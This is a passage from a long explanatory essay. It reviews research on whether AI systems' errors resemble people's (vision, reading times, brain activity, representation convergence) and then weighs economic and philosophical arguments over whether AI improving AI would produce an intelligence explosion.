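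If the classifiers have accuracies *p* and *q*, chance agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they share as many mistakes as chance would produce, and a negative score means they share fewer.

Suppose two classifiers each get 90 out of 100 images right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, the score is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Each makes ten mistakes, and they share four of them, compared with the one expected by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when accuracies are equal, the score is what you would get if one classifier copied that fraction of its responses from the other (here, a third) and gave the rest independently.

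Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. One test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people scored 0.33 on average. ResNet-50, a common network, and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual system of primates, each scored 0.07 with people. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher, at 0.08. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S scored 0.71 with each other, which means they made much the same mistakes as each other but different ones from people.

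### What later models score

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and made 85,120 judgements. The best models had overtaken people in accuracy on twelve of the sets. More accurate models made more humanlike mistakes only on the five sets where people were still ahead, which included sketches and silhouettes.

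Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used the same 17 sets to test newer models, including Imagen, which generates pictures from text. To classify a picture with Imagen, they added noise to the picture and had Imagen restore it as "a bad photo of" a dog, then a car, and so on. They chose the category whose restored picture was closest to the original.

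| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 71% | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| ViT-22B, 560-pixel version | 64% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, 224-pixel version | 84% | 0.20 |

Models' mistakes became much more humanlike between AlexNet and Imagen, though they still resembled people's mistakes much less than two people's mistakes resemble each other. But the most accurate model, the 224-pixel version of ViT-22B, made less humanlike mistakes than ResNet-50. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, Imagen went by shape 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people, whereas most earlier classifiers went by texture.

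Part of the fall may come from the formula, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that vision models first become more like people and then less like them. Suppose a person gets 75% of images right and a machine gets 95%. Even if the machine fails only on images that the person also gets wrong, they disagree on 20% of images, and the score can't exceed 0.27. Klein and colleagues point out that a machine that made no mistakes would score 0 when compared with anyone who made some. A machine that saw exactly as people do, but more reliably, would therefore appear to diverge from them. The same effect may explain some of the difference between the five image sets and the other twelve.

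Klein and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty in the published scores, which earlier papers had left out. The gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable. On Brain-Score, a benchmark of how brain-like models are, any of the top ten models except the leader could have ranked second.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low human scores partly to differences in accuracy. Using recordings from monkeys' brains, it finds an error consistency of 0.13 between networks and monkeys and 0.22 between monkeys, a much smaller gap than Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020.

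Newer tests still find differences between models and people. *LAION-C* (2025) uses distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on images from across the web, and reports scores between 0.15 and 0.45 with people. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), models that read charts made errors in a clearly different pattern from people's on all six tests. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe scenes. Recent models' answers are more like people's, with fewer errors of every type, such as missing an object or inventing one, but the models still sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

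### What language models find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how hard exam questions are for language models and for real students. They ranked the questions by how many of 21 models got them wrong, then compared that ranking with the questions' known difficulty for students. The rank correlation was only 0.13 for 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 students, and 0.39 for school mathematics.

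Exams like these provide evidence that machines differ from people, but almost all the differences were in the models' favor. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were easy for the models, meaning that more than nine in ten models answered correctly. Questions that people found easy and most models failed made up at most 1.3% of any of the four exams. The correlations are low partly because nearly every model gets most of the questions right, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank.

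Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict which questions students would find hard. The average correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rose from 0.24 for GPT-3.5 to 0.44 for GPT-4.1, then fell to 0.34 for GPT-5. The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting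 questions. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

These results count against Kelly's prediction of many hundreds of different kinds of mind, at least so far, since models from rival companies seem to be variations on one kind. They are weaker evidence on whether that kind is unlike us. Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and some wrong answers may tempt people as well as models. As models improve, questions with tempting wrong answers or mistakes in the answer key will also make up a larger share of those the models get wrong.

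### Predicting how people read

Researchers can use reading times to compare how people and language models process text, without relying on mistakes. People slow down at words they don't expect. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a word's surprisal, −log₂ of its probability, measures how unexpected it was. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. If a model's probabilities match people's expectations, its surprisal values should predict how long people spend on each word.

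Early studies found that better models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories, and the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple facts such as the length of each word, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every family, the larger the model, the less its surprisal improved the prediction.

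The larger models' surprisal underestimated reading times particularly for names. Oh and Schuler think the models had memorised sequences from their training text, and so could easily predict names that slow readers down. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler then varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then became less accurate. Even GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on much more text than that. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best predictions come from models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences.

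This is the clearest case of machines becoming less like people as they improve, but their predictions diverged from people's because they grew more accurate. A person who had read and remembered as much would presumably not slow down at an obscure name.

### Predicting brain activity

Vision models show a similar reversal. During the 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) finds that networks now predict these responses less well as their accuracy rises. It also finds that "harmonized" networks, which learn from data on human vision as well as from labelled photographs, avoid this trade-off. The divergence therefore results from how developers trained the networks,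 not from greater accuracy itself.

Language models seem at first to show the opposite trend. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used models' internal activity to predict brain scans of three people listening to stories. Predictions improved steadily with model size, by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Some of the models came from the OPT family, in which Oh and Schuler's 2022 study had found that larger models predicted reading times less accurately than smaller ones.

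Both results can be true because the methods differ. Surprisal is a single number for each word. To predict a brain scan, researchers fit a formula to thousands of numbers from inside the model, giving weight to whichever ones help. A large model may contain a brain-like description of a sentence, and the formula can ignore everything else in the model. Larger models also supply more numbers to choose from. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) adjusted for this and found that size no longer reliably predicted likeness to the brain. It also found that the link between a model's skill at predicting words and its likeness to people faded once models surpassed human proficiency.

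### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) presents the main theory of convergence. A representation is the pattern of numbers that a network produces internally for an input, such as a picture. The paper proposes that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some models learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure.

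Their measure is the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Suppose the three pictures closest to a picture of a sparrow are a robin, a finch and a pigeon in one model, and a robin, a finch and an aeroplane in another. The overlap is two out of three. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that better language models overlapped more with vision models. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they said they didn't know whether to call this weak alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise.

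Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from shuffled data, in which the inputs no longer matched. Measures of overall similarity then showed little convergence. The overlap between the models' nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match. For example, two models may agree that the robin and the finch are closest to the sparrow but disagree on how close they are.

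Others question what the remaining agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity appears only in the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for real representation. This objection is fair for the original scores, but less so for the neighbour overlap that remained after shuffling.

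The hypothesis, even if right, is only about models becoming more like each other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains how to extend it to people. If brains also share this representation, then whatever makes models converge, such as greater size and skill, should also make them more like brains. The results from the visual cortex count against this, and the results from language support it only until models reach about human proficiency.

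### Training a machine to predict people

Developers can also train a model specifically to behave like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The result, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment. It still did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story that framed a task. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's had, although they hadn't trained it on any scans.

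Critics replied that Centaur imitates people's choices without thinking as they do. Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur often kept making the choices people had made under the original instructions, whereas a person would have followed the new order. This suggests that Centaur had partly learned statistical patterns in the experiments' answers, so its answers resemble people's in familiar experiments but not reliably in others.

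Centaur is still useful evidence about divergence, because a modest amount of extra training made a general model's choices much more humanlike. How closely a machine's behaviour resembles ours therefore depends partly on what its developers want. Most want models that give correct answers, and have little reason to reproduce human forgetfulness.

### Patterns that people miss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to fool a machine. Altering the pixels of a dog photograph by amounts too small to notice can make a network classify it as a cat. Many researchers took such failures as proof that networks hadn't learned anything real about dogs and cats.

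In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image classifiers use patterns that people don't. They slightly altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then changed the labels to match the network's mistakes. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a second network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On a standard set with ten categories, it got up to 63% right, when guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish real cats from real dogs but that people don't notice or use.

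Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran later constructed some that fool a network without containing any useful pattern. But Ilyas and colleagues' result does show that a machine's strange mistakes can come from real knowledge. It also shows that a network can differ from people without being worse, since the same patterns help it classify ordinary pictures.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that separated the moves it selected from the ones it rejected. They kept the patterns that were rare in human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions,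 and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the second set.

Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect well, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues had also selected concepts that were teachable, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But it does show that the best human players can learn some knowledge that is new to them.

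### What pulls machines towards people or away

Training on human text and pictures is the most obvious thing that makes AI systems more like people. A model that predicts what people write has to capture some of what they know, believe and get wrong. The same training can also make a model less like people, because it includes far more text than any person could read. The data seem to matter more than the design of the network, at least in vision. Geirhos and colleagues found in a 2021 paper that two networks with the same design trained on different images shared fewer mistakes than two very different networks trained on the same images.

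Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers should make AI systems less like people, because it rewards a right answer whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. Astra's invented shorthand in the ARC-AGI-3 games may be an example. Chess offers a cleaner comparison. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained Maia, a network similar in design to AlphaZero, to predict the moves of amateur players. Maia matched about half of those moves, more than a similar network that had learned by playing against itself.

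The evidence from language models is less clear. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B predicted what students find difficult slightly better with its reasoning mode on (0.36) than off (0.31), but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length. Predicting what people find difficult also doesn't show that a model has difficulty with the same things.

Kelly's preferred explanation is hardware. As Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, a brain has about 86 billion neurons, which work slowly but all at once and store information where they use it. Today's chips are much faster, but they keep moving data to and from a separate memory. This difference affects which networks are cheap enough to build, but a trained network gives practically the same answers on any chip that can run it. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also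 expect future chips to be more like brains and to learn from experience, in which case hardware would start to make AI more like people.

Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. To isolate reinforcement learning, researchers could test how closely a language model matches people's mistakes and reading times before and after that stage of training. If reinforcement learning causes divergence, the later version should be less humanlike on questions where the two are equally accurate. To isolate hardware, researchers would need to train networks suited to different chips on the same data and for the same goal. If the networks still learned to process information in the same way, the material would matter much less than Kelly believes.

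Researchers need a separate test to tell whether a machine is unlike people or simply better than them. Oh and Schuler's 2023 study provides one for reading by comparing models at different stages of training, and its results suggest that the amount of training text is mainly responsible for the drift. For vision, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier, difficult enough that accuracy is about 75%. If people and machines did equally well on such a test, a difference in accuracy could not explain any remaining gap in their mistakes.

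## Would AI that improves AI produce a singularity?

Whether AI that improves AI would set off the intelligence explosion Good predicted depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. As AI improves, it can do more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Economists have long studied the same balance in ordinary research, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion use their equations.

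### A model of the loop

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), sets out the usual starting point, an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of change of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above 0, each percentage gain in *A* takes more research than the one before.

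Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

rate of change of *A* = a constant × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If λ is smaller than β, the exponent is below 1 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises with *A*, and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is roughly the number of times the software doubles when total research doubles. Growth is explosive if *r* is above 1.

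The table gives an example of each case, assuming that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

| | Explosive | Exponential | Slowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Returns, *r* | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Research workforce after each doubling | 2 times larger | 2 times larger | 2 times larger |
| Research needed for the next doubling | 1.41 times more | 2 times more | 2.83 times more |
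| Doubling times in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 12, 17, 24, 34 … |
| Time for ten doublings | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

In the explosive case, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take a total of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. In the slowing case, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the total time has no limit. *A* still grows with the square of time, so its absolute gains keep getting bigger while its percentage gains shrink.

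Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. In the explosive case, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the workforce has grown by 100%. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if the research required for each doubling grows at least as fast as the workforce.

Other equations give much slower growth. Princeton CITP suggests that designing machines may be like playing chess, where large increases in computing power bring modest gains. If the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. That would not be an explosion, although nobody has shown that AI research is like chess.

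### Thorstad's doubts

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines could approach the human level, but he objects to the assumptions about growth.

He defines the singularity hypothesis as three claims: the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows, the growth accelerates for a sustained period, and it continues until a fundamental break in human history, when machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are in control. He bases this definition on the writings of the hypothesis's defenders. In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

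The word "sustained" matters because fast growth often stops. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 paper calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The first is that a claim this far outside ordinary experience starts with a low probability, so its proponents need strong evidence, and showing that an explosion is physically possible isn't enough.

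His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad attributes this to the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't stop the decline.

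Third, a single bottleneck can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, it runs only ten times faster. Fourth, growth has physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove.

Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

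The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. As Ord points out, a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of their strength. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The model above avoids this problem by counting how much research AI can do rather than assigning a number to its intelligence.

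### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad argues that the two best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts. David Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small advantage in design ability enabled Alan Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important.

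Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also infers design ability from intelligence, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer.

Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence grows as design effort (which he calls optimization power) divided by the difficulty of further improvement (recalcitrance). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, he supposes that difficulty instead falls as 1/*I*, which makes the growth rate *I* divided by 1/*I*, or *I*². He bases this on Moore's law, assuming that computers doubled in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort,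 but the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows that effort wasn't constant.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect improving AI to be easy. Engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a brain, feed an AI more data, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to expect any of them to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might pass a threshold after which its own reasoning drives its progress. Thorstad says these two suggestions only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

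Critics replied to Thorstad that, as the table illustrates, economists' growth models can assume strong diminishing returns and still produce an explosion if AI can replace researchers and its output pays for more AI. He answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, because a defender of the singularity hypothesis can always assume enough growth in research effort to overcome them, and that he was asking for a good argument for that assumption. He also distinguished *accelerated* growth, a jump to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, in which the rate keeps rising. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now and the rate then stayed the same, that would be accelerated growth and not a singularity.

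This is a fair reply to Chalmers and Bostrom, who had little data. Since then, researchers have estimated *r* from the history of AI. Tadepalli (2026) collects the published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central estimates run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, with computer vision at about 1.2, and most of the ranges include 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and conclude that the feedback may well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

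The estimates make the growth assumption look less extraordinary than Thorstad thought, though they don't establish that an explosion will happen. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI did all the research, *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

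### Chollet and Yudkowsky

An older exchange concerns whether more intelligence would speed up AI research at all. In 2017 Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

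Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving only the brain is like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He pointed out that people with extraordinary IQs don't have extraordinary power over the world. He also argued that building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation a long time, so no individual could do it, and he expected the same of any single AI trying to build a better one.

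Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that isn't evidence that humans can't. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Its success refutes the general rule that no single system can outdo a civilisation, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, because a program can play millions of games of Go cheaply, whereas testing a research idea may take an expensive training run.

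Chollet's other main argument was that self-improving loops are common and don't explode. Robots help make better robots, conquered land supports bigger armies, and money earns more money. In each case, another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or an opponent pushes back. Chollet said that growth is therefore usually linear or S-shaped, and that science makes roughly linear progress.

Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially, which is a good objection to the claim that no complex system does. But exponential growth has a constant rate, so the example doesn't show that a self-improvement loop's growth rate can keep rising, as it would in an explosion. He broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science and blamed bureaucracy for it.

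The most useful part of the exchange is about what limits AI research now. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers ran at the ordinary speed, progress might become about 50 times faster. With ordinary researchers and computers 1,000 times faster, he guessed that progress would be at most five times faster. Economists have a way to measure these effects.

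### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. AI could enormously increase the amount of thinking that goes into research without increasing the supply of chips. According to Chan and colleagues, a leading company now employs thousands of researchers, but once an AI can match an expert at today's running costs, the company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers.

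How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and clever planning can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

The table shows how research output changes when labour increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. It uses the standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs.

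| Elasticity, σ | Increase in research output |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times |

In the last case, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the same as before: *r* must be above 1. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as AI improves. They think that is implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

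Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to cheaper computing power by using much more of it for each employee, computing power and employees are probably substitutes. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. But the largest models have grown so much that a realistic experiment now needs far more computing power. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would rule out an explosion.

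Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, while the cost of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. That is why the same data led to opposite answers. There are also only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

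The choice between the two depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that if the inputs are complements, an acceleration could last only until computing power ran short, and that nobody has a good estimate of when that would happen.

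Even in the borderline case, σ = 1, returns could be much lower. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume that computing power accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research. If only the other third grows, returns fall by a factor of three. The central estimates, which range from 0.83 to 1.89, would then all be well below 1. The highest, for language models, would fall to 0.63.

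### Work that AI can't do yet

In the model so far, AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, their share limits the speed-up, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design, gives the limit. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their usual pace, research becomes only 20 times faster. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the last 5% might consist of taste, creativity and bureaucracy.

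Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects such limits to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he says an explosion requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but thinks friction will prevent the loop from meeting any of these conditions.

Lambert describes three kinds of friction. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but building a leading model requires balancing many aims, and a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. Running more agents also has diminishing returns, because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. One researcher may be able to direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, managers will still decide which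 projects get computing power that costs billions of dollars.

The second friction matters most for the model because it is a reason to expect λ to be well below 1. A million copies of one researcher would not do a million times the work. Lambert's view that human intuition will remain the final bottleneck is less secure. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Lambert's third friction slows the loop only while companies choose to keep people in charge of the budget. Lambert thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers, so he is arguing against an explosion, not against AGI.

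Amdahl's law also assumes that the human share of the work stays fixed. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times. Tadepalli includes this effect in a model with two conditions for an explosion. AI must become more *efficient* fast enough, so that the same chips do more research, and more *capable* fast enough, so that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking. Tadepalli objects that ordinary models omit the second condition, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

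Gains in AI's efficiency and gains in its capability can't make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. On tests from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from extra computing power, he gets capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), far above the required 1. Efficiency returns are only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain.

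The estimate for capability may be too high. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but AI systems fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. If a few kinds of research stay beyond AI for reasons unrelated to length, such as needing a memory of months of earlier work, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon keeps growing. Here the divergence argument bears on the singularity, since machines with different strengths from ours may leave gaps in the work that the loop depends on. However, developers would have a strong incentive to close such gaps.

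### Data from the physical world

AI systems also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, since a computer can check the answers quickly.

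AI research is partly like this because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biology is different because it depends on the slow experiments that Kelly described. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is extremely good at mathematics, programming and AI research but improves much more slowly at medicine or engineering. Its progress would meet the mathematical condition for explosive growth on one measure, but it would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

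*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the loop also depends on outside money, because companies have to pay for each new generation of models, in the long run by selling the previous one. Customers, courts and regulators take time to adapt. This could slow the loop if the acceleration took several years, but might not matter much if it took 18 months, because a company could already have the chips it needed.

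### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the explosive example, the eleventh doubling would take 11 days, the twenty-first less than nine hours, and the thirty-first about 16 minutes. But a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. The equation allows such short doublings because it assumes that progress is continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord shows that the prediction of a singularity depends heavily on this assumption.

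He calls the time for one turn of the loop the *generation time*. Suppose it is always three months, *A* starts at 1, and each generation adds *A*² to *A*. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth because the growth rate rises at every step. But there are only four turns a year, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite on every date. If *A* grew continuously by the same rule, it would reach infinity after three months.

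Ord proves that a loop made of separate steps reaches a singularity only if *A* eventually passes every finite level and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the second condition because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but they don't meet it because their sum grows without limit.

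How much each turn adds matters little compared with how long it takes. If the generation time halves every turn, adding 1 to *A* each time is enough to produce a singularity. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even a second, no finite gain per turn can produce one. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, the generation time halves because computers design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the singularity would arrive after four years. But chip factories take years to build, however fast the designers think.

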